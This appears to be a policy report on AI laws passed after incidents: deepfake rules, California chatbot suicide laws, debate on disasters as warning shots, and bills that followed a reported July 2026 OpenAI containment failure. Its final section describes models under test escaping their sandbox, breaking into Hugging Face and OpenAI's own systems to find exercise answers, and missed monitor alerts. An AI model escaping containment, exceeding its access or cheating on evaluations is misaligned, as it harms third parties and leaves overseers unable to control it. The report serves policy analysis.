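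Britain acted against both users and platforms. In June 2025 Parliament made it a crime to create or ask for a faked intimate image of an adult without consent, but the government did not bring the offence into force until February 2026. The scandal therefore changed only when the offence took effect. The offence still fits the event better than the American one because it covers making an image as well as publishing it.

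Ofcom, the British communications regulator, investigated X in January under the Online Safety Act 2023, an existing law that requires platforms to deal with illegal content. According to Indonesia Tribune, the maximum fine is 10 percent of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. In September, Ofcom warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images. The X case was apparently still open in October, when Ofcom (2026) published an update on it.

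The European Union went further and regulated the AI systems themselves. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a bill, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to simplify the EU's AI Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) says the proposal contained nothing on sexual deepfakes. National governments and the European Parliament each added a ban to their negotiating positions in March 2026. The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* attributes the pressure for the ban to the Grok scandal.

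The ban covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. A provider, the company that puts a system on the market, breaks the rule if it intends the system for this purpose. It also breaks the rule if the system's design, training or functions make such images foreseeable and reproducible, and the provider has not taken adequate technical measures to prevent them. A business or other organisation that uses someone else's system breaks the rule only if it uses the system specifically to make such material.

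The ban fits the Grok scandal because of the second situation. The Next Web described the political deal as a ban on tools whose "primary purpose" is to undress people, which would probably not have covered a general chatbot. Under the published text, a developer who finds that its image editor will undress a stranger on a simple request must add safeguards before selling it in the EU, even if nobody at the company intended this. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, so regulators have had almost no time to enforce it.

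The same regulation delayed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and education by 16 months, to December 2027. The Commission had proposed a delay before the scandal, so the deepfake ban didn't cause the delay. But people who heard mainly about the ban may not have realised that the regulation weakened other protections.

### Suicides after chatbot use

Two deaths did the most to draw California lawmakers' attention to chatbots. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after forming an emotional relationship with a Character.AI chatbot, StateScoop reports. Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents blame OpenAI's ChatGPT. State Senator Steve Padilla introduced a bill on companion chatbots between the two deaths, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025.

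California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) binds *operators*, meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in the state. An operator must:

- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to a crisis line;
- tell users it knows are minors that they are talking to an AI, and remind them at least every three hours to take a break;
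- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct;
- report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027.

The other duties took effect on 1 January 2026. National Law Review's *WHEN AI FEELS HUMAN* (2026) notes that SB 243, unlike California's earlier bot law, lets people sue. Someone injured by a violation can claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

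A crisis-line referral would probably not have saved Raine. OpenAI has told a court that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The duty to prevent harmful content fits his case much better, but SB 243 doesn't say how well the protocol has to work. An earlier version, summarised by the California Assembly, would have required regular independent audits that could have shown whether an operator's protocol worked, but legislators dropped them. CalMatters (2025) reports that a technology industry group came to support the bill after changes, while child-safety advocates who had supported it turned against it.

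SB 243 looks like the kind of law Edelman warned about, one that reassures the public and suits the industry, but it did not end the pressure for something stronger. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2025 because it might have kept minors off chatbots altogether, but he promised to work on another, in a message reproduced by the California Legislature. Eleven months after SB 243, he signed a second statute, SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Raine. It passed 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. OpenAI also supported it, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

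Adam's Law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), is much more demanding. From July 2027, operators must assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, and take reasonable measures against any they find. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child may use the chatbot for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day. Operators must also try to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, a requirement that fits Setzer's case and was absent from SB 243. Independent audits start in 2029, although companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. Public prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation.

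When a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the statute lets a chatbot's operator either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis helpline. A teenager whose parents never linked an account might therefore get only the helpline. The statute is more flexible than Lecher's account, which says operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

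Adam's Law also seems to leave a gap in protections for minors. It deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors without setting a later effective date, so under California's usual rule those duties end on 1 January 2027. Most of their replacements start six months later. In the meantime, operators would still need a suicide protocol for all users, but would not have to give children break reminders.

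States can also act without a law specific to chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) reports that Kentucky sued the company behind Character.AI in January 2026, accusing it of leading children to harm themselves.

### What the rules require of frontier developers

| Trigger | Remedy | Who is bound | Main duty and start date | Enforcement | Does any duty reach training, testing or internal deployment of frontier models? |
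|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire robocall | FCC ruling on AI voices | Callers | Get consent; February 2024 | Fine and settlement under other phone rules | No |
| Deepfakes of schoolgirls and celebrities | TAKE IT DOWN Act | People who publish images; platforms | Don't publish, May 2025; remove within 48 hours, May 2026 | FTC letters and complaints site | No |
| Grok images | British offence of making intimate fakes | Users | Don't create or request them; February 2026 | Police and prosecutors | No |
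| Grok images | EU ban | Providers and organisations using AI systems | Prevent intimate fakes and child abuse material; December 2026 | Only just begun | Design and training, for these images only |
| Young people's suicides | SB 243 | Chatbot operators | Maintain a suicide protocol; January 2026 | Private lawsuits | No |
| Young people's suicides | Adam's Law | Chatbot operators | Assess risks to children before release; July 2027 | Prosecutors and families, once in force | Testing before release, for harm to children only |

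Both California laws explicitly exclude most internal deployment. SB 243 doesn't count a bot used only for internal research as a companion chatbot, and Adam's Law exempts a company that offers a chatbot exclusively to its own staff. These limits are sensible in laws about children, who don't use companies' internal tools. But they mean that neither law would apply to an AI agent that disabled its monitoring program inside a developer's network.

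The EU ban and Adam's Law are the most relevant to frontier developers, since both can make a company test a model before selling it. But the company would be testing for the wrong behavior. It could show that its model refuses to undress people in images and responds well to a suicidal teenager without learning whether the model would copy itself to another machine.

The sponsors wrote these laws to stop abuse and protect children, so the more important question is whether the laws displaced broader legislation. They did not do so in California, at least in 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53, a safety law for frontier developers, two weeks before SB 243. In Congress, no bill on loss of control was close to passing when the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law, so it is hard to name one that the Act displaced.

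## Would an AI misuse disaster help or hinder action on loss of control?

The deepfake and chatbot laws followed incidents that harmed people one at a time. If a terrorist used AI to start a pandemic, or criminals used it to shut down a power grid, legislators would face far more pressure to act. Some people who worry about loss of control expect such an event to be a *warning shot*, an AI incident short of catastrophe that could persuade people that a greater danger is real. Others expect it to lead only to a crackdown on misuse.

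### Why a disaster might teach the wrong lesson

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to stop companies from building *superintelligence*, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. They set out the pessimistic view in *Will there be warning shots*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligent system that turned against people would not make a clumsy first attempt that somebody could stop. In their view, any disaster that legislators survive will therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and people can blame it on something other than superintelligence.

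Their example is a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might say that the real danger was always the wrong people using AI, so the companies must hurry to build systems that defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies might say that a more intelligent model would have recognized the trick. Either way, they would be using the disaster as a reason to build more capable AI. These replies could persuade people because they might be partly true. Better AI could well speed up vaccine research.

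Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that developers could learn much from an accident. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line, in a cabin filled with pure oxygen. Six of the seven spacecraft they later sent to land on the Moon did so. When a language model misbehaves, its developer typically retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without discovering exactly what went wrong. Legislators would have the same difficulty. Congress could write a good clause on new drugs in 1938 because the cause of the Elixir deaths was known. An inquiry into an AI disaster might identify who typed the request without finding out why the model complied.

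Yudkowsky and Soares cite COVID-19 as a historical precedent. Before the pandemic, some biosecurity experts worried about *gain-of-function research*, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous. Researchers still disagree about whether a laboratory accident started the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares think even a small chance of this should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments. Yet in August 2025 the research was continuing largely unrestricted around the world, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it. COVID-19 is a good example of a disaster that failed to change policy on a closely related danger. But uncertainty about its cause probably made inaction easier, and an AI attack with a known cause would not leave that uncertainty.

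### Eight criteria for a warning shot

In August 2026, researchers who also favour a halt to frontier development proposed eight criteria that a warning shot must meet to lead to effective action on superintelligence. They applied the first seven to several possible disasters. The eighth depends less on the disaster than on whether advocates have prepared for it.

| Criterion | What it requires | AI-assisted pandemic | AI-assisted attack on infrastructure |
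|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event could plausibly happen | Yes, because safeguards are imperfect | Yes, because similar attacks have happened |
| Timely | There is still time to prevent something worse | Doubtful if the pandemic overwhelms society but not AI development | Probably |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Yes | Yes, if people lose an essential service |
| Sudden | It happens fast enough to feel like a single moment | Yes | Doubtful if attacks get worse gradually |
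| Unexpected | It goes beyond what people thought plausible | Yes | Doubtful after years of warnings |
| Attribution | People believe that AI caused it | Doubtful | Fairly likely |
| Backlash | People turn against further AI development | Unlikely | Unlikely at first |
| Response available | A workable policy already has well-placed advocates | Depends on preparation | Depends on preparation |

A pandemic would be frightening enough, but it would be hard to prove that AI contributed to it. Scientists still dispute the origins of the 1918 influenza pandemic and of COVID-19, which caused between 15 million and 35 million extra deaths. Even if investigators traced a virus to an attacker, they would still have to show that AI had made a real difference, and the virus itself might contain no evidence of it.

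An AI company's records might include the attacker's conversations. But a company may keep only the conversations its safety filters flag, and a filter that failed to stop the attacker may not have flagged anything. The attacker could also divide the questions among several accounts, or download a model and run it privately. A company that did find the conversations would have a strong reason not to disclose them.

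Even if investigators proved AI's connection to the attack, scientists would by then be using AI to look for treatments, and governments would want better tools for detecting the next outbreak. So the public could be furious with the attacker and still want more powerful AI.

AI's role is easier to establish in cyberattacks. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that attackers had used its coding tool to carry out most of an operation without human direction. There was also clear evidence that AI coding agents had helped someone break into nine Mexican government agencies.

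An attack on infrastructure would have to disrupt daily life to make much of an impression. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the southeastern United States. The company shut down the pipeline, and drivers queued to panic-buy petrol, although the attack had done no physical damage. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but few people outside the security field remember it.

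Even a memorable attack might not turn people against AI development. After the 2025 operation, Anthropic argued that the abilities that made Claude useful to attackers also made it crucial for defence. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a similar reply after a biological attack. If a hostile government were responsible, people would probably direct most of their anger at that country. The public might lose patience if attacks continued and defensive AI failed to stop them.

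The criteria omit whether the disaster resembles the danger advocates worry about, which is important for loss of control. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares a warning shot to a routine blood test that revealed its author's high blood fat levels and led to an immediate change of habits. The test worked because it measured the risk the author had been ignoring. An AI-assisted terrorist attack would show that people can use AI to kill, but the AI would have done what its user asked. Someone could accept that AI caused the disaster and reasonably conclude nothing about whether AI systems will disobey their operators.

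Even an accident that involved loss of control could be misread. Imagine that an AI system running intensive-care machines in several hospitals starts letting patients die, in a different way at each. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, many people have settled on another explanation or lost interest.

Setting eight separate requirements can make success look less likely than it is. An event with an independent 80 percent chance of meeting each criterion would have only a 17 percent chance of meeting all eight, but past disasters have led to major laws without meeting every one. Love Canal led to Superfund even though it was not sudden. The chemicals had been there for decades, and the protests lasted about two years. The criteria also describe what it would take to halt frontier development, which is much more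 than most bills attempt. California passed SB 53, its safety law for frontier developers, without any disaster like the ones in the table.

### How a disaster could carry a wider law

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence even if superintelligence had nothing to do with the disaster. They cite the Iraq war as a precedent. Terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan organised the attacks of September 11, 2001, but the United States also overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some American officials already wanted to and the attacks gave them an excuse.

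Domestic legislation offers less alarming examples. Thalidomide helped Kefauver pass a requirement that drugs be effective, and Bhopal helped campaigners pass a law on everyday pollution. Similarly, an AI-assisted cyberattack could help pass a rule on containing experimental models, which would address the risk of loss of control even though it would not have stopped the attack.

*Preparing for a warning shot*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why this might work. Governments are reluctant to restrict a technology for what it might do. After an incident, advocates can ask them to respond to a failure that has already happened, which may allow debate on pauses or compulsory oversight that had seemed politically impossible. The argument is most convincing when the proposed rule addresses the failure that occurred. If a criminal misused an AI system that worked as intended,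 advocates of a containment rule would still be asking legislators to act on a prediction.

Other groups would also be ready to use the disaster. AI companies could ask for public money to build defensive systems, and police forces could ask for more surveillance. Mass shootings in Republican-controlled US states led to looser gun laws, which suggests that the better-organised side tends to win. An ambitious bill could also frighten off moderates. Matthew Kahn used this to explain why members of Congress were less likely to support environmental bills connected with disasters.

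Some advocates think action on loss of control doesn't require a disaster. They point out that concern about AI has grown for more than 15 years and rose especially fast in early 2026. Legislators also proposed new bills after OpenAI failed to contain one of its models in July 2026, although the incident was far from a catastrophe. Job losses could also increase the pressure to act.

These advocates also argue that loss of control differs from most dangers because it threatens politicians' own lives, so politicians who understood it would treat it like a possible war. They note that governments recognised how destructive nuclear weapons could be before anyone had detonated one. But the governments that understood nuclear weapons best responded by trying to build them. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted disarmament but never agreed on how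 to achieve it. Politicians who believe that AI could be enormously powerful may likewise decide that their country has to get it first.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary harms make people worry about AI more than predictions of extinction do. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and policy groups, report that public concern rises in response to messages about jobs, relationships or mental health, while campaigns about existential risk have not led to sustained mobilisation. A misuse disaster could therefore bring many new people into AI politics. But people who join because they fear for their jobs may want laws about jobs, so more concern about AI won't necessarily increase support for rules on loss of control.

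### Warning shots and international agreements

Loss of control is partly an international problem, because a system that escaped in one country could do harm in others. A historical comparison of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19 found five conditions that helped warning shots lead to international agreements: an existing, trusted institution, a clear cause, harm that crossed borders, governments with compatible interests, and solutions that were ready to use.

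The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania released very little radiation. Around 140,000 people left the area, and American regulators changed their rules, but governments signed no treaty because the harm stayed within one country. The American nuclear industry set up an institute to inspect plants and compare their safety records, and after Chernobyl, plant operators around the world copied this model. A small incident can therefore be useful later, even if it leads to no treaty at the time.

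Chernobyl met more of the conditions. In April 1986 fallout from the reactor spread across Europe, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had nuclear experts and people who could draft treaties, and both sides in the Cold War belonged to it. Governments adopted two binding conventions within five months.

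The two conventions dealt with what governments do after an accident. One requires them to warn other countries, and the other helps them provide assistance. Both responded to the most obvious Soviet failure, keeping quiet, but neither made reactors safer. Governments didn't adopt a binding convention on the safety of nuclear plants until 1994. An AI disaster could similarly lead governments to agree to report incidents well before they agree on how to prevent them.

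The ozone layer is the most hopeful case. In 1974 scientists proposed that certain industrial chemicals were destroying it, but industry resisted regulation for a decade. The discovery of a hole over Antarctica in 1985 created urgency, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later. By then the United Nations had a forum for negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont had developed substitutes that it could sell at a profit. Countries have since phased out 98 percent of the chemicals, compared with 1990 levels. Unlike the ozone hole, which was a warning about the danger scientists had predicted, an AI misuse disaster would be a warning about a different danger from loss of control.

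COVID-19 killed far more people than Chernobyl but led to a weaker agreement. Governments took more than three years to negotiate the pandemic treaty of 2025, which has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States. Disputes over the origin of the virus made cooperation harder.

The four cases give some reason for pessimism, though they are too few to show which of the five conditions matters most, and they were chosen partly because people who work on AI policy already cite them. An AI-assisted pandemic would cross borders but might have no clear cause, while a cyberattack might have a clear cause but harm only one country. AI also has no equivalent of the atomic energy agency, which has both technical experts and the standing to bring rival governments together.

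### Does a narrow law use up political will?

Even if a disaster made people worry about AI in general, legislators might pass a law against misuse and think that was enough. Psychologists call it *crowding out* when support for one measure reduces support for another. Most of the evidence for this comes from climate policy.

In 2019 three behavioural scientists published six experiments on whether a cheap measure reduces support for an expensive one. The expensive measure was usually a carbon tax. The cheap one was a *nudge*, which influences people's choices without forbidding anything. The government would sign households up with renewable electricity suppliers unless they opted out. Participants imagined they were policymakers. Some could choose only whether to introduce the tax, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In later experiments, the researchers varied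 which policy participants considered first.

| Participants and setting | Support for the tax when alone or first | Support when people could choose a nudge or considered it first |
|---|---:|---:|
| 201 online participants | 70% | 55% |
| Larger repeat of the experiment | 72% | 63% |
| Same, with the tax's costs emphasised | 46% | 38% |
| Green energy nudge | 45% | 26% |
| Unrelated nudge on pensions | 44% | 44% |
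| Tax first or nudge first | 61% | 43% |
| Graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
| Final experiment | 70% | 60% |

Some of the differences, including those in the larger repeat and the final experiment, were not statistically significant on their own. But all the differences except the one for the pension nudge pointed the same way, and the combined effect was clear. People could have chosen both policies, but many seemed to feel less need for a tax once something easier was available.

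The effect disappeared when the researchers told people that the nudge would reduce emissions only slightly. Support for the tax then rose to 72 percent, and support for the nudge did not fall significantly. People who considered the nudge first were less willing to support the tax, but considering the tax first did not change support for the nudge.

The psychologist Elke Weber described a similar tendency among farmers coping with a changing climate. Some wanted a government policy, some changed how they farmed and others looked for financial protection, but none considered that they might need several responses. Weber called this the *single-action bias*, in which people do one thing to relieve their anxiety and then no longer feel pushed to do anything else. Legislators who banned AI-assisted weapons research might feel the same relief and be less inclined to act on loss of control.

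Fear of terrorists using AI could also reduce fear of AI that nobody controls, if people can only worry about so much at once. Hansen, Marx and Weber (2004), in *The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making*, found that Argentine farmers became more concerned about the climate after seeing a forecast, and less concerned about political uncertainty. They suggested that people have a "finite pool of worry".

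Later research makes crowding out look less common. Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, asked Americans whether they supported a carbon tax after some had thought about their own energy-saving habits. Support fell only when people had ticked their habits off a list without connecting them to their values, and when the description of the tax emphasised its cost to individuals. When people connected their habits to their values, support rose. Anthropocene Magazine's *Do small climate habits help or hurt the bigger cause* (2026) reports on a survey that followed people for four years. Those who did more for the climate in their own lives also supported more climate policies, but doing more in one year did not change their support the next year.

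Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, concludes that the effects are often small and that campaigners can avoid them, for example by presenting a modest measure as a step towards a larger goal. She also cites evidence that similar actions tend to reinforce each other, while dissimilar ones may compete. This is hard to reconcile with the pension nudge, which was the least similar measure and did no harm. One possible explanation is that people treat two measures as substitutes when both seem likely to solve the same problem, and as complements when they see both as parts of the same effort.

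It is therefore uncertain whether voters would see a deepfake law and a containment rule as addressing the same problem. If they think of "AI safety" as a single problem, the deepfake law could make the containment rule seem unnecessary. If they think of the two dangers as separate, the law would do less to weaken support for a containment rule, but a deepfake scandal would also do less to build that support.

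The climate results may also not carry over because different people would bear the cost. A carbon tax costs voters money, so they have a motive to believe that a nudge is enough. Most voters would not notice any cost from rules for frontier developers. The companies that would pay have a stronger motive to resist new rules, and they could tell legislators that an existing law already deals with AI. That law might then crowd out further action without any change in public opinion, and surveys of ordinary people would miss the effect.

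### Do worries about AI compete?

The best-known experiments on AI address the opposite question, whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as biased decisions and deepfakes. Critics of existential-risk campaigns have long complained that it does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, or read none. They then rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

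People who read about catastrophe became more inclined to think AI could cause one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment. Their concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, their rating of how much present harms would matter fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment.

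*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in treating this result as support for a general rule that concern about one AI risk doesn't reduce concern about another. Even if extinction headlines don't reduce concern about deepfakes, a wave of deepfakes could still draw attention away from loss of control. Participants in these experiments were already more worried about present harms, so that worry may have been harder to displace. The experiments included a group that read only about present harms, and the data are public, so other researchers could check whether that group became less concerned about catastrophe. Even then, reading headlines is very different from living through a disaster, and people who are concerned about a risk may not support a law to address it.

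### What the order of the laws can show

So far, there is little sign that narrow AI laws prevent wider ones. In California, the more demanding law, SB 53, came two weeks before the first chatbot law. That order did no harm in the nudge experiments, so we can't tell from California what would have happened if the chatbot law had come first.

Congress acted on misuse first, which is the more worrying order. The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law in May 2025, but by December 2026 Congress had still not passed a law on loss of control. This is consistent with crowding out, but also with a law on loss of control never having had enough support. The European Union's deepfake ban doesn't test for crowding out, because the EU added it to the AI Act, a much broader statute that it had already adopted.

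Counting laws can also mislead, because legislatures that care about AI will tend to pass many kinds of AI law, just as people who care about the climate both recycle and support carbon taxes. Narrow and wide laws could therefore appear together even if each narrow law slightly reduced the chance of a wide one.

### What would settle it

A better experiment would separate the effect of a disaster from the effect of the law that follows. Half the participants would read a realistic report of an AI-assisted attack, and the other half would read about something unrelated. Within each half, a third would read that Congress had just passed a law against AI misuse, a third would read that it was debating one, and a third would read nothing about legislation. Everyone would then say whether they supported a rule requiring developers to contain and test their most capable models.

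If the attack raised support and the new law lowered it again, both sides would be partly right, and the sizes of the two effects would show which mattered more. The researchers would need about 1,530 people in each of the six groups, or roughly 9,200 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in support from 60 to 55 percent. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more people than that. The researchers should ask the same people again some months later and repeat the experiment with legislators' staff, who may respond differently from the public.

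The legislative record could provide a second test. Researchers would list every serious AI bill in the American states, then compare states where a narrow bill became law with states where a similar bill failed for an unrelated reason, such as the session running out of time. If wider bills then did worse in the first group, crowding out would be the likely explanation. Committee records would help show how it happened, for instance whether opponents cited the narrow law as a reason to reject the wider one, or whether sponsors gave up duties on developers to get a misuse bill passed. Few states have come close to passing a law on loss of control, so this comparison may not be possible for several years.

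## The bills that followed OpenAI's July 2026 containment failure

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into another company's computers without being told to. Two days after OpenAI admitted its role, members of Congress introduced two bills that explicitly mention loss of control. The incident was much closer than the deepfake and chatbot scandals to the danger that worries many AI researchers, so one might expect the bills to fit that danger better.

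### What went wrong

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, using a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym. The models worked in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that should have kept them off the internet. They exploited unknown flaws in a service connected to the sandbox to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the exercises. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model the company never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models, played a smaller part.

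The agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion the following week and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring detected unusual activity in its own network on 19 July. Staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

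Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from a security monitoring tool.

OpenAI's later account points to several causes:

- OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and it did not run its usual monitor of the models' reasoning. It believes its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.
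- The sandbox depended on a service that had internet access.
- Staff missed or misjudged warnings. One team saw agents using the internet without permission in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation.
- Training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating, and the models rarely gave up. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the exercises, and 93 percent of the exercises the agents discussed with each other came from that group.

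The incident only partly meets the definition of loss of control. The agents acted far outside what OpenAI had authorised, and for weeks nobody with the authority to stop them understood what they were doing. But the company began stopping the test runs the day it noticed the activity in its network.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the break-in as an example of what the bill was for. However, the draft they posted is dated 13 July (Virtualization & Cloud Review, *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced*), so they wrote it before either company disclosed anything.

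The draft *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers companies that offer outside customers an AI system and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The computing power needed to develop the system must also be enough to cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A new model has no revenue from the previous year, so if regulators counted revenue model by model, the newest systems would be exempt at first. The Department of Homeland Security could fix this, because the bill lets it update the definitions of covered companies and systems.

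The department would have to issue rules within 90 days of enactment. A covered company would need the technical ability to stop its system from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a system or disabling one of its capabilities, and the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

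A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
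- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that such an incident had occurred, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the department could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. It could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. Penalties would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an order.

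The Act fits the July incident badly. OpenAI could already stop its models, and did so once it understood what was happening. The research model would probably have fallen outside the Act because OpenAI did not offer it to customers. The Act also counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and this one began inside a test. A regulator could argue that this exclusion does not apply, because the Act defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's servers were not one. That argument might bring GPT-5.6 Sol's smaller part in the break-in under the Act, but a company facing penalties of $2 million a day would certainly dispute it.

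In August, Lieu argued that further unauthorised hacks by AI models made it urgent to pass the bill (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)). By then, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems. According to Axios, those hacks also happened during testing before release, so the Act might not cover them either.

After thalidomide, the FDA revised Kefauver's bill to address what had gone wrong. Lieu and Moran had only two days to make a similar change before introducing their bill. But the testing exclusion was still in the bill in late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed it out.

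### The reporting and audit bills

In June, before the break-in, Moran had introduced a bill that suits the incident better, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Under the bill, the Commerce Department would decide which models, released or unreleased, were dangerous enough to cover. Developers would have seven days to report any sign that a covered model was trying to evade oversight, get around safeguards or gain unauthorised access to other systems. They would also have to report incidents that only luck had kept from becoming serious.

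This bill's testing exclusion is much narrower. It covers only behaviour that appears solely because an evaluation was designed to produce it and that doesn't suggest the model would act similarly in ordinary use. ExploitGym was designed to make models attack the software in its exercises. Breaking into OpenAI's network and Hugging Face's servers went well beyond that, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it.

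Six House members introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act, and it goes further. It is the bill on independent audits described in Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Its duties depend on a developer's size. The top group covers companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, and would almost certainly include OpenAI.

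Under U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a company of that size would have to:

- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how it decides whether to use a model internally;
- hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it follows the plan;
- hire a second, government-licensed organisation to judge whether its safeguards are good enough, with a report at least every six months;
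- send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months;
- report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred.

The Commerce Department could also suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would cover an unreleased research model, and the department could use it before any damage occurred. But the Act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is far worse than what happened at Hugging Face.

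The sponsors developed this bill as part of the broader Great American AI Act, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026). A draft of that proposal had appeared in June, before the incident. It gave companies 15 days to report incidents, compared with 72 hours in the new bill, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an article on the forum LessWrong. The sponsors may have shortened the deadline because of the incident, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

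Before OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Mark Warner had proposed that companies submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing before public release. He then described the incident as "precisely why" such testing was needed, Reuters reports. But OpenAI never meant to release the model involved, so the testing requirement would not have applied to it.

### Which provisions address the causes

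| Cause | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring of the models' reasoning during the test | No | No | Outside assessors could object |
| A sandbox connected to a service with internet access | No | No | Outside assessors could object |
| Warnings that staff missed or misjudged | Reports within 15 days, with testing excluded | Reports within 7 days | Reports within 72 hours |
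| Training that rewarded cheating | No | No | Outside assessors could object |
| Does it cover a model used only inside the company? | Probably not | Yes, if the Commerce Department designates it | Yes |

The reporting deadlines matter because the warnings came well before the agents got into Hugging Face on 11 July. If the alert of 27 June had triggered the deadlines, a report would have been due on 30 June under the FRONTIER Act, on 4 July under the AI Incident Reporting Act, and on 12 July under the AI Kill Switch Act if it had applied.

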